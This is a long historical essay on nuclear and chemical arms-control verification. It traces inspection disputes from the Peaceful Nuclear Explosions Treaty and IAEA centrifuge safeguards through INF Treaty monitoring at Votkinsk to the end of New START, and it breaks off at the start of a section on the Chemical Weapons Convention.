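Production and storage were also hard to limit, since satellites could not see inside buildings. American analysts estimated the number of SS-20s, mobile missiles that the Soviets kept in garages, by counting canisters and garages. Their estimates of spare missiles ranged from one to five per launcher.

Negotiators tried to get around this by requiring limited weapons to look different from permitted ones when seen from above. Under the unratified SALT II treaty of 1979, bombers armed with cruise missiles had to have distinctive external features. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country and face outward, so a photograph could show whether a radar was in the wrong place. American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 465 miles from the nearest border and facing inland. They had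 missed it for roughly 18 months because nobody was looking there.

In a Heritage Foundation paper arguing for stricter inspection, Dewey took the radar as proof that satellites were not enough. But inspectors would not have known to go to Krasnoyarsk until a satellite had found the radar there. The greater failure came afterwards, when the United States complained for years before the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

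### Observers at peaceful explosions

Underground testing continued. In July 1974 the superpowers agreed to keep weapon tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Each would monitor the other's tests with seismometers on its own territory. They would also exchange data on the geology of their test sites, since the same explosion shakes hard rock more than soft. The agreement did not cover nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as digging a canal, which took place away from the weapon test sites. A country could have used a canal project to test a bomb, because the two governments found no way to distinguish a civilian nuclear explosive from a weapon.

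The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 closed this gap. It applied the 150-kiloton limit to each civilian explosion but allowed groups of explosions totaling up to 1,500 kilotons. Groups were a problem for seismologists because the tremors from, say, ten charges set off close together merge by the time they reach a distant station, which could hide one charge far above the limit. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* describes the solution, under which access increased with the opportunity to cheat.

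| Planned yield | What the other side could do at the site |
|---|---|
| Below 100 kilotons | Nothing; it relied on its own seismometers and on data from the host |
| 100 to 150 kilotons | Send observers to check the geology, if both sides agreed they were needed |
| Group of 150 to 500 kilotons | Send observers by right and measure each explosion |
| Group of 500 to 1,500 kilotons | Also set up local seismometers to detect an undeclared explosion |

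The observers would measure an explosion by recording how fast its shock wave traveled through the nearby rock. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave through the same kind of rock, so they could work out the yield without examining the device.

American diplomats called this a "singular breakthrough" because the Soviet Union had never before agreed to on-site observation on its own territory. The breakthrough was narrow, because the host chose the place and date and could pick ones that exposed nothing secret. Observers attended announced events and had no right to visit a place because they suspected something there. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they could learn what the agreement required and little that would help in a war. The arrangement also remained untested, because the treaty took effect only in December 1990 and the Soviet Union had carried out its last peaceful explosion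 in 1988.

Soviet negotiators went further in the talks on a complete test ban that they began with the United States and Britain in 1977. The three governments dropped the annual inspection quotas they had failed to agree on in 1963. Under the terms in their 1980 joint report, a country that suspected a secret test could present its evidence and request an inspection, and the other country could accept or refuse with reasons. Moscow would therefore have had no binding duty to admit foreign inspectors. A refusal would have looked suspicious but would not have shown that a test had taken place.

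The Americans therefore wanted good instruments inside the Soviet Union as well. Each station would have a seismometer in a deep borehole, a continuous record and protection against tampering. The Soviets accepted the idea of ten such stations on their soil but wanted ten on British territory too, some in British possessions overseas. Britain offered one. It had already decided to take part in stations and inspections in the Soviet Union only through the Americans. This time a Western government was resisting the burden of equal treatment, because of the stations' cost and doubts about their usefulness rather than fear of spying.

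*The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* records that the talks stopped in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had wrecked relations. Nobody found out whether the Soviet Union would have allowed an inspection if asked.

### Who would watch the civilian plants?

The Soviet Union was much keener on inspecting other countries. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to place all their civilian nuclear material under safeguards. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses records, measurements and visits to check that nobody is diverting uranium or plutonium to bombs. The treaty imposes no such duty on the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

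West Germany and Japan objected that inspectors could pass industrial secrets to competitors. Goldschmidt, in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, describes a broader fear behind this objection. The nuclear powers could already apply the results of their military work in civilian industry, and now only their competitors would have to open their plants to inspectors. Although the espionage was a prediction, the treaty's text did impose this unequal burden.

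The Germans also worried about who the inspectors would be. In May 1968 a German delegate told other diplomats that Moscow was already training scientists from non-nuclear countries for the job, according to the *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs* (1968). The delegate feared that the IAEA would give too much weight to Soviet views. West Germany and its neighbors preferred to rely on Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency. Moscow replied that this would let the Germans partly inspect themselves. As a compromise, Euratom kept its system and the IAEA verified Euratom's findings.

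To answer the complaint of unfairness, President Lyndon Johnson and the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, offered in 1967 to open their countries' civilian plants to the IAEA. American and British firms would then run the same risk of espionage. The Soviet Union announced that it would not do so under any circumstances.

The United States and Britain gave up little by making the offer. They could exempt any plant on grounds of national security, and Goldschmidt, who chaired the IAEA's board when he wrote his account, doubted that the agency would spend much money looking for diversion in countries that already had the bomb. He compared them to a traveler who chooses which suitcases the customs officers may open. Britain still accepts safeguards subject to exclusions for national security (UK government, 2024). It could also legally withdraw material from safeguards for military use,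 according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026).

Stricter rules for inspectors did more to protect industrial secrets. An IAEA committee worked them out in 82 sessions in 1970 and 1971. Inspectors would normally go only to "strategic points," places in a plant chosen jointly by the state and the agency. *Safeguards* (Ungerer 1971), whose author represented West Germany in Vienna, lists the other protections. The agency could ask only for information it strictly needed and had to keep commercial secrets. The state could reject individual inspectors, and the rules limited the amount of inspection. The Soviet member of the IAEA's board praised the same protections for trade secrets and sovereignty, although the agency would not be inspecting Soviet plants.

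Strategic points work because inspectors can check a plant's uranium much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel factory starts the month with 10 tonnes of uranium, receives 5 and ships 6. It should have 9 tonnes left. If the inspectors find 8.9, they need an explanation for the missing 100 kilograms, which may be residue in the pipes, a measuring error or a theft. They can make these checks at the gate and the storeroom, without learning how the factory makes its fuel. But the larger the plant, the more uranium an ordinary measuring error can hide, and the method does not cover uranium that never passes a strategic point.

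### Two hours to cover the machines

This second weakness matters most in plants that enrich uranium. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and bombs to about 90 percent. A centrifuge separates the two kinds by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. Operators connect many centrifuges into cascades, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. The design of the centrifuges is a valuable trade secret, and it would also help a country that wants nuclear weapons. An operator could therefore keep out the inspectors sent to prevent proliferation by arguing that their visits might spread the design.

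The conflict peaked at Almelo, the Dutch plant of Urenco, a British, West German and Dutch consortium, when inspectors asked to enter the centrifuge hall and the operators refused. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a former IAEA negotiator recalls that the agency could not give assurances against diversion or higher enrichment if its inspectors stayed outside the hall. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, found from government files that such disputes had delayed a common approach for more than a decade. The three partners also disagreed with one another, and in late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors.

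In the early 1980s the three countries joined the United States, Japan, Australia, the IAEA and Euratom in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. West Germany and Japan did not accept the American view that NPT safeguards should also look for undeclared material. The negotiators left that question unresolved and looked for measures that all participants could accept.

In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), American engineers compared 290 combinations of instruments and access for a plant planned in Ohio. They explained that an inspector inside the building might notice an undeclared supply of uranium, a hidden store of it or a change to the pipes. Alternatively, the inspector could stay outside while plant employees carried a sealed radiation detector through the hall. The inspector would then need proof of where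 the employees had held the detector and whether they had used it properly. The engineers considered this option the most difficult and doubted that it was feasible.

The project settled on a limited number of unannounced visits to the halls at random times. Operators had to let inspectors in within two hours of a request. *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs* (Laughter, 2009) explains that two hours was long enough to cover proprietary equipment but too short to remove all evidence of illicit work. Inspectors could also take radiation measurements and attach seals that would show tampering. The participants concentrated on detecting highly enriched uranium because low-enriched uranium cannot be used directly in a bomb.

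All the measures came into use at Capenhurst, Urenco's British plant. Urenco and its partner governments later chose a disused centrifuge plant there to train inspectors and test their equipment, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst*. In the best-known theft of Urenco's designs, A. Q. Khan copied them in the 1970s while working for a Dutch contractor and took them to Pakistan. That suggests employees were a greater danger than inspectors, though inspectors saw much less. Laughter notes that by 2009 the inspection system required too much labor for the largest new plants, and that several newer owners of centrifuges, including Brazil and Iran, had taken no part in designing it.

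### The panels at Resende

Brazil ran a secret nuclear weapons program from 1975 until the late 1980s, as the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) recounts. It then renounced such weapons in its constitution and joined the NPT. In 2004, as Brazil prepared to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, inspectors found much of the equipment hidden. Brazilian officials admitted hiding it and claimed that their centrifuges were up to 30 percent more efficient than earlier ones, the Arms Control Association reported, and that competitors would steal the design if inspectors saw it. They instead offered tests of the uranium entering and leaving the plant and of the surrounding area.

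Squassoni and Fite report in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that Brazil wanted permanent screens because it considered two hours too short to cover the sensitive parts. These included an unusual arrangement of two magnetic bearings, where other designs had one.

*Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, a 2004 article in *Science*, set out the critics' case. Because the machines were hidden, inspectors could hardly be sure that none was piped to a secret supply of uranium. If the machines were as efficient as Brazil claimed, inspectors might underestimate a plant's capacity. Suppose they thought it could do 100 units of enrichment a year when it could really do 130. The operator could use the other 30 on undeclared uranium, and the declared books would still balance. The article estimated that Resende's first machines could make enough material for five or six warheads a year if Brazil reconfigured them, though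 it found little evidence that Brazil intended to.

It argued that Brazil used the screens to hide where the design came from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German centrifuge firm, whom Germany wanted to prosecute for selling blueprints to Iraq. There were reports that he had helped Brazil too. This is suggestive but far from conclusive, because Brazil would have covered the same parts whether it had invented or copied them.

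In October Brazil showed inspectors the pipes and valves and kept other components behind panels. According to the Arms Control Association, a Brazilian official told reporters that the IAEA had by then stopped asking for "total and unrestricted access." Brazil and the IAEA agreed in principle in November. Squassoni and Fite describe a compromise that let Brazil keep the bearings covered in the first group of centrifuges but required it to redesign the casings for later ones. The IAEA added surveillance where uranium gas entered and left the cascades.

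These terms largely met the critics' main objection, because inspectors who could follow the pipes could look for any that should not be there. Inspectors could also measure the declared uranium, but they still could not tell by looking at the centrifuges how efficient the machines were or whether their design was copied. Brazil's willingness to show more as the talks went on makes its stated reason more credible. Pride also played a part, and Brazilian diplomats resented any comparison with countries that had recently admitted to secret nuclear work.

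One of those countries was Iran, which was building its own enrichment plant at Natanz. The article in *Science* warned that Iran could demand whatever Brazil obtained, because the NPT gives no legal ground for treating the two differently. That risk existed even if Brazil was honest. But the final terms were a much weaker precedent than the original refusal, because a government that invoked them would also have had to show its pipes and valves.

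## 1985 to 1991: Moscow accepts inspectors and Washington hesitates

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985, and in August the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. On December 5 he wrote to President Ronald Reagan that if Washington joined the halt, American inspectors would be welcome in the Soviet Union to resolve questions about cheating. Moscow had already agreed in the test ban talks of 1977 to 1980 to consider requests for visits, so the letter was less of a break with 25 years of refusals than Time magazine suggested it might be. Gorbachev's wording was also vague enough that Moscow could still refuse inspections.

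Reagan suggested that experts from both sides discuss verification, but he was not eager for a complete test ban even if inspectors could check it. The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing, partly for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defense plan. Late that December the United States exploded a device in Nevada that was designed to turn a nuclear blast into a beam of X-rays that could destroy a missile. By this time inspection was no longer the main American objection to a test ban.

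Private scientists took up the offer instead. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near each country's main test site. By July an American team was recording tremors at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometers from the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. The team could measure the background noise and how well the local rock carried vibrations, which seismologists needed to estimate how small a test they could detect. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviet military protected information about its bombs by making the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions.

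At a conference in Stockholm in September 1986, 35 states from Europe and North America accepted a binding duty to admit inspectors. They agreed to announce large military exercises in advance, and a state that doubted whether another was keeping this promise could demand an inspection, which the other could not refuse. The inspectors could enter the country within 36 hours of the request and spend up to 48 hours inspecting from the ground, the air or both. The host could close sensitive points to them and did not have to accept more than three inspections a year.

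Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, came to Stockholm in person to announce that Moscow would accept inspections. As recently as February 1986, in separate talks on troops in central Europe, the Soviet side had proposed letting the inspected state refuse, according to American briefing papers in the Reagan Library. The Stockholm rules covered Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals, so the Soviet Union opened much of its own territory while the United States opened only its forces in Europe. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987.

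Missiles were the most important subject. In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometers. NATO responded in 1983 by stationing American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviets walked out of talks on limiting such weapons. The talks resumed in 1985. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in principle to remove these missiles from Europe, with each side keeping 100 warheads elsewhere. Gorbachev accepted an exchange of data and on-site inspection of both the missiles to be destroyed and those that remained. He also made the deal depend on confining SDI research to laboratories, which Reagan refused. On February 28, 1987, Gorbachev dropped this condition for a deal on these missiles.

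### Washington reconsiders its own proposal

On March 12, 1987, the United States presented its terms for inspection. Each side could visit any suspect site in the other country at short notice, with no right of refusal, and each would station about 200 inspectors at six to 14 missile facilities. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, an American official conceded that the Soviets could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters. The United States would then ask to see the headquarters of the KGB, the Soviet security service, but the official expected both sides to show restraint.

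In the early 1980s, Baker, Hart and Doherty told the Pentagon in *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification* that the most useful inspections would have to be fairly intrusive. They warned that the United States and its allies might find such inspections unacceptable, even before the question of Soviet agreement arose.

Some American officials and senators voiced doubts within days of the March proposal. Secretary of State George Shultz said it was easy to talk about verification, but "when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter." Senator Pete Wilson of California, which had many missile plants, foresaw a "hellish problem," the Los Angeles Times reported in *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* Senator Dale Bumpers thought Congress would have to pass a law before Soviet inspectors could enter private plants, though Pentagon officials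 doubted that this was necessary. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, argued that the United States would gain on balance because, as the more open society, it had more to learn from a visit.

Moscow then agreed, and on April 14 Gorbachev offered Shultz an inspection system that went beyond what the Americans were ready to accept, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research institute that has published Soviet and American records of the talks. In July he accepted another American proposal, to abolish these missiles worldwide instead of letting each side keep 100 warheads, and to include missiles with ranges down to 500 kilometers.

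In late August, with Reagan's approval, the United States withdrew its demand for permanent inspectors at Soviet missile plants and sharply narrowed the right to visit suspect sites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*, the CIA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had objected to such inspections where Soviet visitors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany did not want inspections near their sensitive bases. A Pentagon official told Time that the idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall."

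These were largely the objections that Soviet negotiators had raised for decades, and Washington had usually treated them as excuses.

The Reagan administration attributed its change of position to the planned worldwide ban. If neither side may own any missiles of a certain type, a single one in a satellite photograph proves a violation, and nobody has to count missiles against a limit. There is also no permitted force whose maintenance and training launches could hide banned missiles. This is a good argument for fewer inspections, but American officials told the Los Angeles Times that it was secondary to the objections from agencies and allies.

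The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), an originally secret history prepared for the Senate, explains that the government weighed the benefits of inspecting suspect sites against Soviet access to sensitive facilities and private property in the United States. It decided that more limited inspections served American interests better. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, said in a December 1987 speech that only inspections at any time and place would offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, but that giving the Soviets that right on American territory was not in the national interest. The speech is included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988).

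Reagan's statement announcing the new terms, in the Reagan Library's *INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Agreement Materials (3)*, calls them the most stringent verification of any arms control agreement in history. They were stricter than the terms of earlier treaties, but the statement does not mention that he had just given up the strictest part.

The same file contains a different objection from Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, who doubted that inspections would work at all. He wrote that a country that could be trusted to allow effective ones would probably not need a treaty. But Frank Carlucci, the national security adviser, warned in July 1987 that the Senate might balk at a treaty with weak verification, especially since Reagan had spent years accusing Moscow of cheating.

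Accounts differ on whether the March proposal was sincere. Time reported that some hard-liners had seen strict inspection as a way to get the Soviets to reject a treaty. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association gave a less sinister explanation, that nobody had thought seriously about what Soviet inspections would mean for American facilities. His explanation fits the events better, because a government that had planned on a refusal would have had less reason to spend weeks consulting five allies about Soviet visits to their bases. But both explanations could be true of different officials.

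### What inspectors were allowed to do

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on December 8, 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Both sides had to list their missiles and launchers and say where they kept them, and the inspections started from these lists.

| Inspection | When | Purpose |
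|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The first months after the treaty took effect in June 1988 | Count missiles and launchers and compare them with the declared numbers |
| Elimination | Up to three years | Watch the owner burn, blow up, crush or cut up the missiles |
| Close-out | After a site stopped handling banned missiles | Check that nothing remained |
| Short-notice | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five and 10 a year for five | Return to listed sites to check that no missiles had come back |
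| Permanent monitoring | Around the clock for up to 13 years | Watch the gates of one missile plant in each country |

The short-notice visits were a form of routine inspection, because a country could use its quota only at sites on the lists. The inspectors flew to an entry point and then named the site they wanted to inspect. The host had nine hours to get them there, and a team of up to ten normally had 24 hours at the site.

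The treaty also let inspectors look into any building or container at the site, but only if it was big enough to hold a banned missile, one of its stages or a launcher. They could open a garage or a long crate but not a filing cabinet. Soviet negotiators had at first assumed that inspectors would only count the missiles their hosts showed them, and had also resisted visits at such short notice.

Inspectors did not examine the most secret parts of the missiles. Each country could remove the nuclear device and the guidance system before sending a missile to the destruction site. American negotiators preferred this because verifying the destruction of warheads would have been very difficult. But both countries could then reuse the nuclear material, so the treaty did not reduce the stock of material for bombs. According to an official American message in the Federation of American Scientists'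 *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, the short-notice inspections were designed to protect weapons and intelligence sites that the treaty did not cover.

### Ruling out an SS-20 at Votkinsk

The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed town west of the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20. It also assembled the SS-25, a mobile long-range missile with one warhead, which the treaty allowed. Washington had already given up its demand for permanent inspectors at such plants when Soviet negotiators disclosed, in October 1987, that the two missiles had very similar first stages, the sections that burn first after launch. An inspector could not easily tell these stages apart, so the Soviet Union might build SS-20s under cover of SS-25 production.

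The Soviets themselves proposed that Americans watch the plant's gates. In return, Soviet inspectors would watch the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made stages for the Pershing II. Each side could station 30 people at the other's plant. Perle, who had recently left the Pentagon, told the White House in November that rushing to finish the treaty risked mistakes on this issue.

The inspectors at Votkinsk only had to establish that whatever left the plant was not an SS-20. They could do this in stages, and they did not need to find out how an SS-25 worked.

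Inspectors could search a truck or railway car only if it was long enough to carry a banned missile. Measuring a sealed SS-25 canister was not enough to rule out a hidden SS-20, because the canister was slightly larger and the smaller missile could have fit inside, as The Moscow Times explains in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

The Americans therefore had the right to image every missile canister that came out. Their machine sent X-rays through the canister, like a very large airport scanner. A picture of a small section was enough if it showed a dimension in which the two missiles differed. To use invented figures, the second stage might be 1.5 meters wide on the banned missile and 1.6 meters wide on the permitted one. An image showing the edges of the stage 1.6 meters apart would then rule out the banned missile, without needing to show the guidance system or the warhead.

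Eight times a year, inspectors could also have one end of a canister opened and measure the stages inside. These checks would have been weak on their own. If the plant had shipped 80 canisters a year and four had contained SS-20s, eight random openings would have found at least one of the four in about 35 percent of years. The openings were mainly useful as a check on the X-ray images, since inspectors measuring the stages might still find a missile disguised well enough to pass the X-ray.

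The scanner was not ready until early 1990. That March, the Soviets drove three missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them, because they had not yet agreed with the Americans on how to operate the machine and what it would record. Washington protested, and scanning went ahead after the two sides agreed on procedures.

A second check took place at former SS-20 bases where the Soviet Union now kept SS-25s. Warheads give off neutrons, and an SS-20 carried three warheads while an SS-25 carried one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how Americans measured both types in the summer of 1989 to obtain reference readings. At later visits they held a detector against the outside of each canister while their hosts watched. If the reading was within 50 percent of the SS-25 reference, the missile passed. If not, the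 Soviets had to open the canister. The rule could allow for measurement error because three similar warheads would produce roughly three times as many neutrons as one.

The Soviets could have beaten this test by fitting an SS-20 with a single warhead, so the inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviets to slide back the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and bring out the missiles so that satellites could photograph them.

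### The results

According to the Federation of American Scientists, American teams carried out 114 baseline inspections in 60 days, covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet teams carried out 31. By June 1991 each side had used its full quota of 60 short-notice inspections, and the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reports that Soviet inspectors arrived in July 1988 at Magna, at the General Dynamics plant in San Diego and at several American military bases. The treaty had replaced an open-ended right to search for violations with a list of sites, which gave the owners time to prepare. A joint commission dealt with complaints and practical questions. It met 26 times in 13 years, and the two countries made 16 amendments to their detailed inspection rules, according to the U.S.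 Department of State.

The inspections were very good at confirming that declared missiles were gone, but less useful for finding undeclared ones. A newspaper clipping in the CIA file from February 1988 describes a Pentagon dispute over whether the Soviet Union had more SS-20s than the 650 it had listed. Inspectors could not settle the dispute because they could visit only listed sites. Nitze answered that a hidden force would be of little use, because the Soviets could not test the missiles or train troops to fire them without being noticed.

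In 1990, after the fall of the Berlin Wall, the East German government disclosed that it had SS-23s, a shorter-range missile that the treaty banned. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them too. Inspectors had not found any of these missiles. Moscow had supplied them without telling the American negotiators, and maintained that it had handed them over before the treaty and no longer owned them.

Thomas Halsted, a former official of the American arms control agency, thought the inspections were oversold. In *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, he predicted that a visit that found nothing would not reassure suspicious Americans, because they would assume the Soviets had moved the evidence. He also saw almost no reason for Moscow to cheat, since it could openly build more SS-25s, which could hit the same targets as the SS-20. Carlucci also acknowledged this in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*. Halsted's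 prediction proved too pessimistic, since the visits did build some confidence between the two militaries. But because Moscow had so little reason to cheat, the INF record is good evidence that inspectors can confirm an agreement both sides want to keep, and much weaker evidence that they would catch a government determined to break one.

### Why did Moscow change its mind?

Economic trouble, a common explanation for the Soviet reversal, probably made Gorbachev want arms agreements in general, and these required inspection. But it does not explain why he offered more inspection than Washington would accept. The economy was stagnating, oil prices collapsed in 1986, and he wanted to spend less on weapons, but the economy had also stagnated under his predecessors, who had offered nothing similar. On February 25, 1987, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote a memorandum whose main argument, as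 the National Security Archive summarizes it, was political rather than economic. Yakovlev urged Gorbachev to seek a separate missile treaty because a scandal had weakened Reagan and little time remained before he left office. A bold offer would also limit the damage to the Soviet image in Europe from resuming nuclear tests. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, agreed the next day.

The change of leader fits the dates better. Within about two years the Soviet Union accepted inspectors for military exercises and missiles, and in August 1987 it accepted them in the talks on chemical weapons. Gorbachev also let a group of American congressmen photograph the disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk. Brezhnev's government had already accepted observers at peaceful nuclear explosions in 1976, but the earlier concessions had taken years of bargaining, while under Gorbachev concessions came in several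 negotiations at once.

The Soviet military had its own reason to support the treaty. American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet targets within minutes, and the generals were willing to give up more than twice as many missiles to get rid of them. They were much less happy about losing the SS-23, whose range they considered too short for the treaty to cover. They would presumably also have preferred a treaty without inspectors.

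A complete ban also removed much of the old objection that a count of the remaining weapons would give the other side a list of targets, since SS-20 bases that were about to close had little value as targets. The sites that would stay in use, such as Votkinsk, were few enough to negotiate over one by one.

Gorbachev may also have been testing whether the Americans meant their demands for inspection. He reportedly told American visitors that they might find the Soviets more demanding on inspection than the United States was. At the Washington summit in December 1987, Akhromeev offered inspections to count the bombs on each bomber, and Nitze answered, "We cannot agree to that." Moscow could now portray the United States as having something to hide, much as American officials had once portrayed the Soviet Union when it refused inspections.

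But a bluff does not explain what the Soviets did next. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history shows their negotiators arguing over how much warning a site would get and which buildings inspectors could enter, details that would matter only if they expected inspectors to come. The agency had an interest in making the final terms look hard-won, and the National Security Archive's account is more favorable to Gorbachev, but the two are compatible. Gorbachev made sweeping offers, and his negotiators then tried to limit what they would mean in practice. The offers had propaganda value, but the Soviet government also kept its promises after Washington had scaled back its demands.

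It therefore seems to me that the new leadership is the best-supported explanation, and that the military's wish to remove the American missiles made the change easier. Coe and Vaynman's explanation, the invention of inspections that revealed less, fits the United States better than the Soviet Union. Gorbachev accepted broad inspection in April 1987, months before the two sides worked out the narrower version that Washington needed before it could sign.

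### START, New START and the end of inspections

The next treaty, on long-range missiles and bombers, was harder to inspect because it would limit the weapons instead of abolishing them, so inspectors would have to count what each country kept. Agencies in Washington still disagreed over how to do this. According to a declassified CIA paper (1988), an American draft on inspections had gaps in several major areas, and some officials had formally objected to showing it to the Soviets.

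The two countries signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991. It let inspectors choose a missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads before opening the nose, a simple form of managed access that let inspectors see the number of warheads but not their shape. The treaty also kept inspections of suspect sites, but mainly for plants that each side had named in advance. The United States had moved a long way from its March 1987 proposal and never returned to it. START expired in December 2009, and the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk ended with it.

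The INF Treaty remained in force after its inspections ended in 2001. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond the permitted range. Russia denied it, and in January 2019 displayed the missile's launcher and canister to foreign officers in Moscow. American officials stayed away because a static display could not show how far the missile could fly. Their objection was reasonable, although Russia could also complain that Washington had refused the only access it was offered. The United States left the treaty on August 2, 2019, and Russia also declared it over.

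New START, which took effect in February 2011, allowed the United States and Russia each to inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Together they carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. In August 2022, when the United States wanted to resume inspections, Russia withdrew all its sites from them. It said Western sanctions on flights and visas kept Russian inspectors from traveling, while American inspectors could still come to Russia. The United States replied that Russian inspectors could travel and that it was ready to receive them.

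In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START altogether, giving reasons other than travel, which suggests that travel had not been the main obstacle. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and called it absurd to admit American inspectors to them. This objection had more substance, because drones had struck bases that inspectors were entitled to visit. But Russia also tied the treaty's future to American policy on Ukraine in general, so it was using inspections for leverage as well as protecting its bombers. That June the United States stopped sending Russia notifications about American forces and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

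Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits. Without inspections, they depended mainly on satellites, which again left the number of warheads on each missile in doubt. New START expired on February 5, 2026, without a successor, so neither country had a treaty right to inspect the other's nuclear forces.

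## 1984 to 1997: the chemical industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The INF Treaty brought Soviet inspectors to the gates of a private missile plant in Utah. A ban on chemical weapons had to bring foreign inspectors inside ordinary factories, because many of those factories could make poison gas. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink that a chemist can turn into mustard gas in one step. Companies now make millions of tons a year of phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, for industrial use. A plant that makes the pesticide methyl parathion could make the nerve agent sarin in the same reactors.

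Satellites cannot tell a chemical weapons plant from a commercial one, and an inspector walking through might not be able to either. Weapons production usually calls for corrosion-resistant reactors and special containment, but a government that cared little about its workers' safety could use standard equipment and replace it as it corroded. Inspectors therefore needed to take samples and read production records as well as look around, all of which could reveal how a company made its legitimate products.

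### What a visit could give away

Chemical companies leave much of what they know unpatented, because patents publish their ideas and foreign competitors may ignore the patents. A trade secret may be as simple as when and in what order chemicals enter a reactor. The Office of Technology Assessment listed ways a visitor could learn such secrets. An instrument panel shows the temperature and pressure, and the label on a drum may identify the supplier and the purity of a raw material. Residue from a valve may contain traces of another product made on the same line. Production records may name the customers.

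Makers of specialty chemicals had much more to lose from inspection than bulk producers did. Ralph Johnson, a vice president of Dixie Chemical, a specialty producer in Texas, explains why in *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on the treaty. Producers of bulk chemicals such as polyethylene can license the process from one another, so they compete on scale, location and the cost of raw materials. A specialty producer makes small batches by a method it developed itself and does not sell. Johnson expected that an inspector who watched one of his reactors would learn the ingredients, catalyst, temperature, pressure and reaction time.

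Samples could reveal secrets even if the inspector saw nothing. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, told the committee about mock inspections that the US government had run. At two chemical plants, the inspectors used a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates a mixture into its compounds and identifies each one by the masses of its fragments. At one plant they could detect a batch at least three weeks after production had ended. At the other, soil and water from outside the buildings revealed the product and some of the chemicals used to make it.

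At a rocket propellant plant, chemists identified classified ingredients from soil and water collected within a few meters of the buildings, though they could not work out the exact recipe. They used a wider range of methods there, many of them unsuitable for a treaty inspection. The instrument also keeps some residue after cleaning, so an inspector could take it home and analyze the residue later.

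### Washington proposes, then retreats

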